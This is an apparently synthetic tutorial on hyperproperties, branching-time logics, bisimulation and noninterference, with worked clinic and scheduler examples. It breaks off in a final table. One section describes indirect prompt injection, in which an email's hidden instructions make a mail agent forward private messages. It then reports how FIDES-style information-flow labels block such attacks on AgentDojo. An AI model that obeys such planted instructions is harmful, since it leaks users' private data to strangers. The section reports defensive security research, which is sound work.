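# Hyperproperties and branching-time properties: classifying values that no single trace can settle

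## Traces, trees and two ways to compare systems

Hyperproperties and branching-time properties are two classes of requirement on a system, meaning anything that moves from one state to another in steps, such as a program, a machine, or a clinic with its queue. A record of one run cannot show whether a system meets either kind of requirement.

Suppose a clinic's computer stores a patient's diagnosis and prints a bill. The record contains one diagnosis and one bill. To tell whether the bill depended on the diagnosis, we would also need to know what bill another diagnosis would have produced. Now suppose a person sat in the clinic's waiting room all afternoon. We can't tell from the record whether that person could still have gone home, because it is "waiting" from beginning to end whether the door was open or locked.

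Answering the question about the bill requires comparing runs with each other, and requirements of that sort are hyperproperties. The question about the waiting room falls under branching-time properties, because the answer depends on knowing which continuations were still open at each moment.

### A system and its traces

Finkbeiner and Rabe (2014), in *The linear-hyper-branching spectrum of temporal logics*, use the standard model of a system, the Kripke structure. It has a set of states, an initial state, a function that gives each state's possible next states, a set of basic facts, and a labelling that gives the facts true in each state. Every state must have at least one next state, so every run is infinite. If a real process stops, the model repeats its last state forever.

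A waiting room gives a very small example, system A, which has two states labelled "waiting" and "home". The system starts in "waiting", and at each step from there it can stay or move to "home". The only step from "home" leads back to "home".

- A *state* is a complete condition of the system, including everything that bears on what can come next. System A has two.
- A *path* is an infinite sequence of states that the system can go through. One path of A visits the first state three times and then stays in the second for ever.
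- A *label* is the part of a state that goes on record. The label of A's first state is "waiting".
- A *trace* is the sequence of labels along a path. The path just described has the trace waiting, waiting, waiting, home, home, and so on.
- The *trace set* contains every trace that the system can produce from its starting state. A's trace set contains the endless wait and every trace that begins with one or more "waiting" labels and continues with "home" for ever.

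A label usually omits some information about its state, so two states with the same label can differ in what may follow them. Two different paths can then have the same trace.

### Requirements on a trace, a trace set or a tree

A *trace property* is a requirement that each trace meets or breaks on its own. Formally, it is a set P of traces, and a system satisfies it when every trace of the system belongs to P. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. An inspector could check the traces one at a time without going back to an earlier one.

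A *hyperproperty* is a requirement on a system's whole set of traces. Formally, it is a set H of trace sets, and a system satisfies it when the system's trace set is a member of H. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a one-second limit on a service's mean response time over all runs. A service can have a very slow run and still meet that limit if such runs are rare, so whether one run's delays are acceptable depends on the delays in all the others.

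Every trace property P has a counterpart among the hyperproperties, the set of all trace sets contained in P, which Clarkson and Schneider call the lift of P. The interesting hyperproperties, including secrecy, are not the lift of any trace property. To see why secrecy is not, consider systems with a secret bit and a public output bit, and suppose that some trace property P captured the requirement that the output not depend on the secret. A system whose only trace is "secret 0, output 0" satisfies the requirement because it has no second trace that could reveal a dependence, so its trace must belong to P. The same is true of a system whose only trace is "secret 1, output 1". A system that prints its secret has exactly these two traces, so it satisfies P even though it leaks the secret. Finkbeiner and Rabe use a similar argument, with a single-trace system, to show that a logic of single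 traces cannot express a standard secrecy requirement.

A *branching-time property* is a requirement on the tree of possible continuations. The root of the tree is the starting state, and each state has a branch for every possible next state. An example is the requirement that, from every state the system can reach, some continuation leads back to the starting state. As Finkbeiner and Rabe explain, the tree shows when the choices between traces are made, which a list of traces does not show.

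Here, "branching-time property" means only a requirement that the trace set alone does not settle. The literature often uses the term more broadly, for any requirement about the existence of paths. That would include "some run reaches home", which anyone with the trace set could decide by looking for a trace that contains "home".

### The waiting room with a trap

System B is the same waiting room, except that its "waiting" state has a third possible step, to a trap state. The trap is also labeled "waiting", and its only step leads back to itself.

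| System | State | Label | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a1 (start) | waiting | a1, a2 |
| A | a2 | home | a2 |
| B | b1 (start) | waiting | b1, b2, b3 |
| B | b2 | home | b2 |
| B | b3 (trap) | waiting | b3 |

A path of A either stays in a1 for ever or visits a1 some number of times n, with n at least 1, and then stays in a2. B has paths of the same shape through b1 and b2, so every trace of A is also a trace of B. B has further paths, which visit b1 some number of times and then stay in b3. But each of these has the trace waiting, waiting, waiting and so on without end, and that trace was in the set already. Both trace sets therefore consist of

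- "waiting" for ever, and
- for each n = 1, 2, 3, …, "waiting" n times and then "home" for ever.

Two systems are *trace equivalent* when their trace sets are the same. A and B are trace equivalent.

A stricter way to compare two systems is to match their states, where a state may be matched with several others. The matching is a *bisimulation* if it meets two conditions. First, matched states have the same label. Second, if either of two matched states has a step to a new state, the other has a step to a state matched with that new state. Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation matches their starting states.

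Suppose that a bisimulation matched a1 with b1.

1. From b1 there is a step to b3. So there must be a step from a1 to some state that matches b3.
2. Only two steps lead out of a1. The step to a2 is no use, because a2 has the label "home" and b3 has the label "waiting". That leaves the step from a1 to itself, so the bisimulation must match a1 with b3.
3. From a1 there is a step to a2. So there must be a step from b3 to some state that matches a2.
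4. The only step from b3 leads to b3, and its label is "waiting", while a2 has the label "home". The required step does not exist.

So no bisimulation relates the two starting states. The contradiction comes from following the systems for two steps and checking each time what could come next, which is information that no trace contains.

Two systems can be bisimilar even if one has more states. System C is like A, except that home has two rooms, both labeled "home", and the person can move between them. If we match the two waiting states with each other and a2 with both rooms, every step in either system has a counterpart in the other, so A and C are bisimilar. Bisimilar systems are trace equivalent, because any path in one has a step-by-step match in the other. The converse is false, as A and B show.

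Mennicke's lecture course *Concurrency Theory* (2025) has a similar pair. One machine delivers coffee after a coin; the other may instead get stuck after the coin. Both have the same finite traces: nothing, a coin, and a coin followed by coffee. With infinite traces, an endless standstill would distinguish the faulty machine, unless the sound machine could also stand still for ever. System A can also wait for ever, so infinite traces do not distinguish it from B. If a rule guaranteed that no execution stays in a1 or b1 for ever, A would lose the trace of endless waiting, but the trap in B would still produce it, and the trace sets would differ.

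### The swap test

The pair suggests a test for placing any requirement: swap a system for a trace-equivalent one and ask whether the verdict can change.

A hyperproperty H passes by definition, since membership in H depends only on the trace set. Conversely, if no such swap ever changes a requirement's verdict, the trace sets of all the systems that satisfy the requirement form a hyperproperty with the same verdicts. A single pair of systems with the same traces but different verdicts is enough to show that a requirement fails, while showing that it passes requires an argument that covers all such pairs, usually the observation that the definition mentions only traces.

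A branching-time property has the same truth value for any two bisimilar systems, so duplicate branches in the tree make no difference to it, but it has different truth values for some pair of trace-equivalent systems. Failing the test is therefore not enough to make a property branching-time. "The system has exactly two states" fails because it is true of A and false of B, but it is also false of C, which is bisimilar to A, so it depends on how someone drew the model.

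The result of the test also depends on the labels. If b3 is labeled "trapped", B has traces that A lacks, so the two are no longer trace equivalent and the pair proves nothing. In the extreme case where every state has its own label, a trace reveals the whole path and the trace set reveals every step between reachable states, so no branching is hidden.

Clarkson and Schneider work near this extreme. Their traces are sequences of states, and a state can contain as much as the modeller likes. For systems with labelled transitions, each element of a trace includes both the underlying state and the transition label. This lets them count as hyperproperties several requirements that look like branching-time ones, including definitions of secrecy in terms of bisimulation. Focardi and Gorrieri had found such definitions more expressive than trace-based ones, but their traces recorded only the labels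 of actions. Clarkson and Schneider see no contradiction between the two results, because the notion of state differs.

### Four logics and where they come from

The distinction between single lines of events and trees is older than the word "hyperproperty". In the late 1970s Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic, with its operators for "always" and "eventually", into the study of programs. Leslie Lamport recalled in a note on *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’* that the logic confused people at a Stanford seminar around 1978. In Pnueli's logic, "not always true" means that a statement becomes false at some time, but most computer scientists took it to mean that the statement might become false.

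Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, traced the confusion to two views of time. In linear time, only one future will occur, so whatever is not never true must be true sometime. In branching time, all possible futures count, and "not never" requires only that some possible future contain the event. Lamport proved that no linear-time formula is equivalent to the statement that an event is possible. Adding an execution to a system can make a previously impossible outcome possible from some state. It cannot make a false linear-time formula true, because the formula must hold on every execution, and the larger system includes all the original ones. This argument distinguishes possibility from trace properties but not from hyperproperties, which can require that some trace exist.

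Lamport preferred linear time for concurrent programs, where many processes run together, arguing that only one of the possible runs takes place. Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, objected that Lamport had compared two particular logics and drawn conclusions about all such logics. They agreed that linear time is generally enough for checking an existing program, but argued that a complete specification may need to assert that alternatives exist. The debate went on for years. Vardi (1998), in *Linear vs. Branching Time*, examined the widespread belief that requirements are easier to write in linear-time logic and easier to verify in branching-time logic.

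Linear-time temporal logic (LTL) describes single traces. Its operators include G for "always" and F for "eventually", so G(request → F response) means a response eventually follows every request. A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its traces do.

CTL\*, which Emerson and Halpern defined in their reply, adds the path quantifiers A ("for all paths") and E ("for some path"), which range over paths starting at the current state. In its simpler fragment CTL, every temporal operator comes directly after a path quantifier. For questions about options, the combinations EF and AG matter most. EF p is true at a state when some path from it reaches a state where p holds, and AG p is true when p holds at every state reachable from it. AG EF home therefore means that from every reachable state some path leads home, which is true of system A and false of system B.

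A CTL\* formula can quantify over many paths but can refer to only one at a time. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) give the example AA φ, where the path from the second quantifier replaces the path from the first, so φ cannot be used to compare the two. They solve this by naming the paths. A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers over named traces, followed by an LTL formula in which each atomic proposition is labelled with the name of its trace. For example, ∀π. ∀π′. G(output_π ↔ output_π′) requires any two traces to agree on the output at every step. HyperCTL\* also allows quantifiers inside the formula, so a new path can start from the state that an earlier path has reached.

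Clarkson and Schneider had named the class six years earlier, coining "hyperproperties" in 2008, according to Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025). Finkbeiner adds that many fields had studied such requirements long before. Goguen and Meseguer had published their secrecy condition, noninterference, in 1982, and Clarkson and Schneider credit McLean with the first formal treatment of security policies as properties of trace sets. Clarkson and Schneider added a general theory of the class. Finkbeiner and Rabe later placed the four logics on two scales, one from linear to branching and the other from one path at a time to several. They proved that no HyperLTL formula distinguishes trace-equivalent systems and no HyperCTL\* formula distinguishes bisimilar ones.

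## Noninterference: outputs that do not depend on a secret

Noninterference, Goguen and Meseguer's secrecy condition from 1982, requires that nothing one group of users does can change what another group sees on the same machine. According to SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, it has served well as a foundation for military secrecy rules, where people with different clearances share a system. At the clinic, the doctors who enter diagnoses are the first group and the front desk that prints the bills is the second.

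### Deleting the secret commands

In the 1982 model, a machine has a set of states and responds to commands from its users. One function gives the next state for each state, user and command, and another gives what each user sees in each state. The machine is therefore deterministic, so the same commands always lead to the same state.

Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on the 1982 paper, explains that a secret group does not interfere with a public group if deleting the secret group's commands from any sequence of commands does not change the outputs the public group sees. At the clinic, the front desk would have to get the same bills even if the doctors had never typed anything.

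Clarkson and Schneider turn the policy into a condition on trace sets. They mark every input and output as either public or secret. Write pub(t) for the sequence of public inputs and outputs in a trace t, and sec(t) for the sequence of its secret inputs. A deterministic machine with trace set T satisfies noninterference when

∀t ∈ T. ∃t′ ∈ T. sec(t′) is empty and pub(t′) = pub(t).

In words, for every trace there is one with no secret inputs and the same public events. Without the restriction to deterministic machines, this condition is known as noninference. Finkbeiner writes it in HyperLTL with h for the secret input, l for the public input and o for the output, and lets "false" stand for an absent secret input:

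∀π. ∃π′. G(¬h_π′ ∧ (l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′))

Suppose an auditor has one trace from the clinic's machine. A doctor enters "asthma", the desk asks for a bill, and the machine prints 80 dollars. The trace could come from a clinic with a flat fee of 80 dollars, whose machine satisfies noninterference, or from one that charges 80 dollars for asthma and 50 when there is no diagnosis, whose machine violates it.

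A longer trace cannot show whether the outputs depend on the secret. If the machine prints 80 dollars after "asthma" and then 50 after "flu", the trace could have come from a machine that charges 80 for the day's first bill and 50 for the second, whatever the doctors enter. Any trace could have come from a machine that ignores the secret commands and follows a fixed script for its public outputs. So no trace property can capture noninterference, just as none could capture the requirement on the secret bit.

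The deletion test covers only secrets that arrive as commands during the run. Slides from Purdue University list among the model's implicit assumptions that the initial state contains no sensitive information. If yesterday's diagnosis is already on file at the start, a machine that prints it on every bill passes the test, because deleting today's commands does not change the bill. The slides also raise doubts about how well the model suits real systems that store sensitive files.

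### Two versions for systems that make choices

Many systems can respond to the same inputs in more than one way. Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons to model such nondeterminism: the order in which a computer runs its processes may vary, and a modeller who doesn't know the probabilities of different outcomes may record only which ones are possible. Two later versions of noninterference treat these systems very differently.

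*Observational determinism*, in the form that Zdancewic and Myers gave it in 2003, requires the system to look deterministic to the public. Any two traces that look the same to the public at the start must look the same to the public throughout:

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′)

This version also covers secrets present from the start, because it compares runs whose starting states differ only in their secrets. In a model with one starting state, the first step can set the secret, and the comparison begins after that step. Clarkson and colleagues give two one-line programs that violate this version. The program "l := h" copies the secret h into a public variable l. The program "if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 0" never copies h, but the value of l reveals whether h is 0.

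Observational determinism rules out some harmless systems. If the clinic prints a random receipt number on each bill, two runs with the same public start can show different numbers, so the clinic violates the property even though the numbers do not depend on any diagnosis.

*Generalized noninterference*, which McCullough proposed in 1988, allows the random receipt numbers. For any two traces, there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other:

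∀t₁, t₂ ∈ T. ∃t₃ ∈ T. sec(t₃) = sec(t₁) and pub(t₃) = pub(t₂)

Then an observer who sees the public events of t₂ cannot rule out any sequence of secret inputs the system allows, because some trace combines that sequence with exactly those public events.

### A secure system that leaks after a deletion

Clarkson and Schneider use a small system to show what can go wrong with this guarantee. It holds a secret bit h and randomly chooses to output 0, 1, or h. Here it is next to three other systems, with each trace shortened to a pair of secret and output.

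| System | Possible pairs (secret, output) | Observational determinism | Generalized noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | yes | yes |
| Flips a coin and ignores h | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | no | yes |
| Outputs 0, 1 or h | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | no | yes |
| Always outputs h | (0,0), (1,1) | no | no |

If we delete the first two behaviours of the system that outputs 0, 1 or h, only "output h" remains, and the system prints its secret every time. The deletion adds no behaviours, but it removes the pair (1,0), which was the reason an observer who saw a 0 could not exclude a secret of 1.

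Engineers routinely make deletions like this. In stepwise refinement, a programmer starts from a specification that leaves many choices open and narrows them in stages until a computer can run the result. Each stage permits a subset of the earlier behaviours. Refinement never breaks a trace property, since every remaining trace already satisfied it, but it can break generalized noninterference.

A hyperproperty is *subset-closed* if it still holds after any traces are removed. Generalized noninterference is not subset-closed, because the third trace it requires may be removed. Observational determinism is subset-closed, because it requires only that pairs of traces agree, and the pairs that remain after a removal still agree. Clarkson and colleagues note that this makes a system immune to "refinement attacks", in which someone exploits the choices a specification left open.

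This limits how much a person should rely on the weaker guarantee. A clinic might defend its billing software by saying that it could print any amount for any diagnosis, but that defence is worthless if the clinic's own settings mean it never does.

The coin-flipping system and the one that outputs 0, 1 or h also have the same trace set, so by the swap test no hyperproperty over these labels can distinguish them, though only the second ever reads the secret. (Definitions of secrecy based on bisimulation can depend on more than the trace set.) The two systems can still differ in how often the output equals the secret. If the second system picks each of its three options a third of the time, its output equals the secret in two runs out of three, so an observer who guesses that the output is the secret does better than chance.

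Clarkson and Schneider's probabilistic noninterference adds these odds to the model. It requires each public record to have the same probability from any two starting states that look the same to the public. Clarkson and colleagues suggest that the program with three options might be acceptable if its choices make the output uniform. They also point out that an adversary who can influence the choices could use the program to extract the secret. When the odds do not depend on h, the output is uniform for both values of h only if the program never takes the option of printing h.

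### What two finite traces can prove

A hyperproperty is *k-safety* if every violation can be shown by at most k finite traces and cannot be undone by extending those traces or adding others. More exactly, every system that violates it has a set M of at most k finite prefixes of its traces, such that any system whose traces extend all the prefixes in M also violates it.

Observational determinism is a 2-safety property. A violation consists of two runs that have the same public start but different public outputs at some later step. If the clinic's machine starts twice from publicly identical states and prints 80 dollars in one run and 50 in the other, no further run can make those outputs agree.

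Generalized noninterference is not k-safety for any k, because we can add the missing combinations of secret inputs and public events to any finite set of finite traces, and the enlarged system satisfies the requirement. If an auditor has a thousand logs from the clinic and none combines "asthma" with a bill of 50 dollars, the auditor has not proved a violation, because the next run might contain that combination. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that all safety hyperproperties are subset-closed, so the deletion example alone shows that generalized noninterference is not a safety hyperproperty.

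Whether the 1982 policy is a safety hyperproperty depends on which systems are considered. It is one for deterministic machines, because two runs with the same public inputs, one with secret inputs and one without, prove a violation if their public outputs differ. If nondeterministic systems are included, the policy technically does not meet the definition, because a system can then violate the policy merely by being nondeterministic.

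### Running two copies side by side

A violation of observational determinism needs only two traces, so a checker can look for one by running two copies of the system. This is called *self-composition*, and for the clinic it works as follows.

1. Make a second copy of the billing program and rename its variables, so that "bill" becomes "bill′" and the copies cannot affect each other.
2. Start both copies with the same public inputs, and let their diagnoses differ in every possible way.
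3. Check that bill = bill′ at every step.

The last step is an ordinary safety check. Each trace of the combined system contains both runs, so one bad trace shows a violation, and existing tools for trace properties apply. Clarkson and Schneider generalize this from two copies to k. For every k-safety hyperproperty of a system S, there is a safety property that holds for k parallel copies of S exactly when the hyperproperty holds for S. In one of their examples, a secret is split into k shares that together reveal it, and the requirement that the system never output all k shares, even across different runs, is k-safety.

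Each added copy multiplies the number of states to check. Two copies of a machine with 1,000 states have up to a million combined states, and three copies have up to a billion. A third copy is also not enough to check generalized noninterference, because the checker has to find a suitable third run for each pair of runs, while the method of copies only checks that something holds for all combinations of runs.

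Finkbeiner's survey gives the computational complexity of model checking, which means deciding whether a finite system satisfies a formula. The complexity depends mainly on how often the formula switches between "for all" and "there is".

| Requirement | Quantifiers | Cost in the size of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Observational determinism | ∀∀ | nondeterministic logarithmic space (NL) |
| Noninference | ∀∃ | polynomial space (PSPACE) |
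| Generalized noninterference | ∀∀∃ | polynomial space (PSPACE) |

Problems in NL can be solved in polynomial time, but all known algorithms for the hardest problems in PSPACE take exponential time. Each further switch of quantifier adds another exponential to the running time. Even the NL case can be slow in practice, because size is measured in states, and a circuit with 30 bits of memory can have about a billion of them.

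One shortcut for checking a formula that switches once from "for all" to "there is" treats the check as a game. One player builds the "for all" traces state by state, and the other responds by building the "there is" trace. If the second player has a winning strategy, the system satisfies the formula. But the second player may have no winning strategy even when the system satisfies the formula, because they must choose each state before seeing how the other traces continue.

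### Privacy with intended disclosures

Noninterference forbids public outputs from depending on the secret at all, even when everyone wants them to. A password checker has to reveal whether a password was correct. A patient may want the pharmacy to know about a prescription and the insurer to know a price category. Noninterference rules out all of these disclosures, so it is far too strict as a definition of privacy.

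The usual reply is *declassification*, a stated exception for the information that the system is meant to release. Clarkson and colleagues write one for a password checker that reads a password in its first state and reveals in the next whether it was correct:

∀π. ∀π′. (same public inputs at the start ∧ X(pw_π ↔ pw_π′)) → same public outputs throughout

Here X means "at the next step" and pw means that the password was correct. Two runs may look different to the public only if the password was correct in one and wrong in the other. The clinic could have a similar rule that any two diagnoses in the same price category must lead to the same bill.

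With the exception, the formula still compares two traces at a time, so the requirement remains 2-safety and subset-closed, and self-composition still works. Deciding what belongs in the exception is harder. The logic can enforce that decision, but people have to make it on other grounds. For example, if the clinic names the whole diagnosis as the item to release, a machine that prints every diagnosis on the bill satisfies the requirement.

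Noninterference can also be too weak, depending on what the modeller lets the observer see. Clarkson and colleagues give the program "while h > 0 do h := h − 1", which counts the secret h down to zero. It satisfies observational determinism, but anyone with a clock can estimate h from the running time. Zdancewic and Myers's definition also allows a program to leak information by whether it terminates. In both cases, the remedy is to add more of what the observer can notice to the labels, which makes the requirement stricter.

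Another weakness of noninterference is that it doesn't limit what an observer can infer using outside knowledge. It only rules out dependence of the output on the secret within the system. For example, a bill on a cancer clinic's letterhead reveals a great deal about the patient, even if the machine prints the same letterhead for everybody. People who care about privacy usually care about such inferences too.

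### Labels for language-model agents

The conflict between secrecy and useful disclosure has become a practical problem for AI agents, programs in which a language model selects which software tools to call. An agent with access to someone's mailbox may read an email with hidden instructions to forward private messages to a stranger, an attack called indirect prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that tracks where an agent's data came from and who may see it.

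FIDES labels every piece of data with its authorized readers and whether its source is trusted. Derived data inherits the restrictions of everything that went into it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dave another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. FIDES treats a language model's output as derived from everything the model has read, because there is no precise way to tell which parts it used. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) still describes precise tracking through model outputs as a challenge.

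Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy. One rule allows an agent to send a message only if all recipients are authorized to read the message's content. Another allows consequential actions only if the decision to take them is based on trusted data.

With labels alone, one untrusted email would block most of what the agent could do afterwards. FIDES therefore keeps restricted data in named variables, which the model can pass to a tool without reading. If the model needs to know something about the content, it can ask a second, isolated model, whose answer must have a fixed form, such as yes or no. As a limited form of declassification, a policy can then permit the use of a yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit.

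Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference would be too restrictive for such an agent because it would in effect prohibit any publicly visible tool call after any call that might read a secret. They therefore use a weaker guarantee, *explicit secrecy*. Let g be the combined effect of the steps the agent has taken on the stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that if two data stores agree on all public items, they still agree on them after g is applied to both.

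Explicit secrecy applies the same steps g to both stores, even if the agent would have taken different steps with the second store's secrets. It therefore rules out the direct copy "l := h", but it doesn't cover what an observer may infer about the secrets from which tools the agent calls, the order of the calls, or timing.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated environments, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on an agent without label checks and none on any agent that had label checks. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

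| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Average completion across the four environments falls from about 84% without protection to about 50% with FIDES, which is about 8 points higher than for an ordinary agent with the checks added. That lead grows to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. The attack count is good evidence that the checks stop hijacked agents from reaching an attacker's goal, but it does not measure how much an observer could infer from an agent's choice of tools.

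The number of attacks that succeed without checks has since fallen. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), every model tested resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack environment without any policy enforcement. *SPA* (2026), which tests agents that plan before they act, reports only four successful attacks without information-flow control. With it, none succeeded in 949 runs, but task completion dropped from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many of the rejected plans would have passed untrusted data to a tool that accepts only trusted data. On this evidence, the attacks that the checks stop in a benchmark are a weaker reason to use them than their guarantee, which does not depend on how the model behaves.

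Some of the measured drop in task completion comes from the choice of comparison. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier tests required protected agents to finish tasks without human help, but compared them with unprotected agents that in effect had unlimited human approval for their actions. Real products often ask a person to approve consequential actions, so Kolluri and colleagues counted the tasks each agent could finish without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and a new version that takes the policies into account when planning finished 59.1%.

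This new agent can ask its user to vouch for untrusted data, and one approval covers all the later steps that rely on that data. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting it ask to declassify private data in the same way, but decided against it. They argue that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation, so the user has to approve each tool call that would disclose private data separately.

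## Secrecy that depends on when a choice is made

Noninterference and its variants judge a system by its trace set. Finkbeiner and Rabe give a small program for which the trace set is not enough. It has three processes, each of which runs once:

- Process 1 reads a secret bit and stores it.
- Process 2 outputs 0.
- Process 3 outputs 1.

No process prints the secret, but the public sees the order of the outputs. The scheduler, which decides which process runs next, determines that order.

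### Two schedulers with the same traces

A *free* scheduler picks the next process at each step. If process 1 runs first, the bit is already in memory when the scheduler chooses between processes 2 and 3, so its choice can depend on the bit. If it runs process 2 next when the bit is 0 and process 3 when the bit is 1, the first output equals the secret.

A *committed* scheduler fixes the whole order before any process runs. It can't access the bit at that point, so the order reveals nothing about the bit.

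To compare the traces, let each state's label record which process runs next, the bit that process 1 has just read, and the output that has just appeared. The label doesn't record the rest of a committed order. These are the traces in which process 1 goes first, with the last label repeating for ever:

| Bit | Order | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | start; P1 next; bit 0, P2 next; output 0, P3 next; output 1, end |
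| 0 | 1, 3, 2 | start; P1 next; bit 0, P3 next; output 1, P2 next; output 0, end |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | start; P1 next; bit 1, P2 next; output 0, P3 next; output 1, end |
| 1 | 1, 3, 2 | start; P1 next; bit 1, P3 next; output 1, P2 next; output 0, end |

The free system can produce all four traces because after either bit it can pick either process. The committed system can too, because it can commit to either order and then read either bit. The same holds when process 2 or 3 goes first, so both systems can combine each of the six possible orders with either bit, and their trace sets contain the same 12 traces.

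Any hyperproperty over these labels must therefore classify both systems the same way, so it misclassifies one of them. Observational determinism rejects both because the outputs can appear as 0, 1 or as 1, 0, even though the committed system is safe. Generalized noninterference accepts both because each bit can occur with each order of outputs, even though the free system can leak.

The two systems have different trees and are not bisimilar. In the free system, one state labeled "P1 next" follows the start, and it has four possible next states, one for each combination of bit and next process. In the committed system, two states with that label follow the start, one for each order, and only the bit is undecided in each. A bisimulation would have to match the free system's state with both of these. But the free system's state can step to one where process 3 is next, and the state committed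 to the order 1, 2, 3 has no such step.

The timing also determines which traces a scheduler can remove. Suppose only two of the four traces remain, the one with bit 0 and order 1, 2, 3 and the one with bit 1 and order 1, 3, 2. The outputs then reveal the bit. A free scheduler can cause this by always choosing the order that goes with the bit in these two traces. The committed system also has these two traces, but its scheduler could exclude the other two only by controlling the bit.

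### Comparing paths from a later state

The right requirement for this program is that the outputs may depend on the schedule but not on the secret. Finkbeiner and Rabe write it in HyperCTL\*:

∀π. G(P1_π → ∀π′. ∀π″. G(out_π′ ↔ out_π″))

The formula requires that, from any reachable state where process 1 is next, all paths produce the same outputs. Its inner quantifiers start new paths at the state that π has reached, which HyperLTL does not allow. The committed system satisfies the formula because its order is already fixed at every such state. The free system violates it because paths with outputs 0, 1 and paths with outputs 1, 0 leave the same state.

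So some privacy properties are not hyperproperties, at least while the labels omit the scheduler's plan. In principle, the formula is no harder to check than observational determinism. A checker can run two copies of the system from each state where process 1 is next and compare their outputs.

However, a scheduler that tosses a coin after process 1 has run would violate this requirement even if the coin has nothing to do with the bit, because the formula in effect treats every choice made after the secret enters the system as one that might use the secret. This is sensible when nobody knows how the scheduler works, but too strict otherwise.

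Clarkson and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which the secrets are the program's own choices. The program makes two choices, then sets a public variable l to 0 or 1 depending only on the first. An observer can work out the first choice from l but learns nothing about the second.

If the first choice instead has no effect and the second sets l to 0 or 1, the program's traces stay the same, but l now reveals the second choice. The formula ∀π. X ∀π′. X(l_π ↔ l_π′) requires all continuations after the first choice to agree on l, so it is true of the original program and false of the rearranged one.

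A related formula in *The Hierarchy of Hyperlogics* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2019) describes the creation of a secret. It requires that at some point a path can split into two that look the same to the public but differ in a secret at the next step. Finkbeiner and Rabe connect this use of branching time with the insight, which the computer scientist Robin Milner attributed to Carl Adam Petri, that information enters a nondeterministic process in finite amounts over time. A tree shows the states at which the information enters.

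### What the logics can distinguish

Finkbeiner and Rabe's first theorem is that HyperLTL distinguishes exactly the systems that trace equivalence distinguishes. The proof has two halves.

- HyperLTL cannot distinguish more, because its quantifiers range over the trace set and its other operators depend only on the traces chosen. Two systems with the same trace set satisfy the same formulas.
- It cannot distinguish less, because LTL is part of HyperLTL and is already enough. If a finite system has a trace that another finite system lacks, some finite beginning of that trace is also missing from the other system. An LTL formula can forbid exactly that beginning, and then only the other system satisfies it.

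Finkbeiner and Rabe's second theorem is that HyperCTL\* distinguishes exactly the systems that bisimulation distinguishes. HyperCTL\* can separate any two finite systems that are not bisimilar because it contains CTL\*, which already has a formula to do so. To show that HyperCTL\* cannot separate two bisimilar systems, they build up a formula piece by piece. At each stage, every path chosen in one system has a counterpart in the other that matches it state by state.

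1. A basic fact has the same value on matched paths, because matched states have the same label.
2. A temporal operator such as "next" or "always" moves along all the chosen paths by the same number of steps, and the remainders of matched paths still match.
3. A quantifier chooses a new path from the current state. The other system can answer each step of that path with a step to a matched state, which gives it a matching path of its own.

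Negation, "and" and "or" preserve the agreement. At the beginning no paths have been chosen and the starting states match, so the whole formula has the same value in both systems.

Although CTL\* has path quantifiers, Finkbeiner and Rabe prove that it cannot express observational determinism, a form of secrecy, without the extension to hyperproperties.

The proof for LTL resembles the earlier argument about the secret bit. If an LTL formula expressed observational determinism, some trace would have to violate the formula, since otherwise every system would satisfy it. But a system with only that trace is observationally deterministic, so it would have to satisfy the formula, which is a contradiction.

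CTL\* formulas can depend on how a system branches, so this argument is not enough for CTL\*. The proof instead merges two harmless systems into a harmful one. Let K₁, K₂, K₃, … be systems with a single path each. In Kᵢ, the public signal *a* appears only at step i.

1. Suppose a CTL\* formula φ expresses observational determinism. Each Kᵢ has only one trace, so each satisfies φ.
2. The formula φ has a finite number n of subformulas, so there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of them that a state can satisfy. With 10 subformulas there are at most 1,024 combinations. Since there are infinitely many systems, two of them, Kᵢ and Kⱼ, must have the same combination at the state just after the start.
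3. Build a system M with one starting state and two branches. One branch continues like Kᵢ after its start and the other like Kⱼ.
4. M's starting state has the same label as that of Kᵢ. Whichever branch a path takes, its next state satisfies the same subformulas as the next state in Kᵢ. A CTL\* formula examines one path at a time, so every subformula has the same value at the start of M as at the start of Kᵢ. Therefore M satisfies φ.
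5. But M has a trace with *a* at step i and another with *a* at step j, and both begin in the same way. M violates observational determinism, which contradicts the assumption about φ.

The result concerns formulas about the system itself. Clarkson and colleagues note that a CTL\* formula can express observational determinism if it describes two copies of the system running side by side. They doubt that this works for noninference or generalized noninterference, which require some trace to exist for every choice of other traces.

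The four logics fit into a grid, shown here with a requirement for each.

| | One path at a time | Several paths at once |
|---|---|---|
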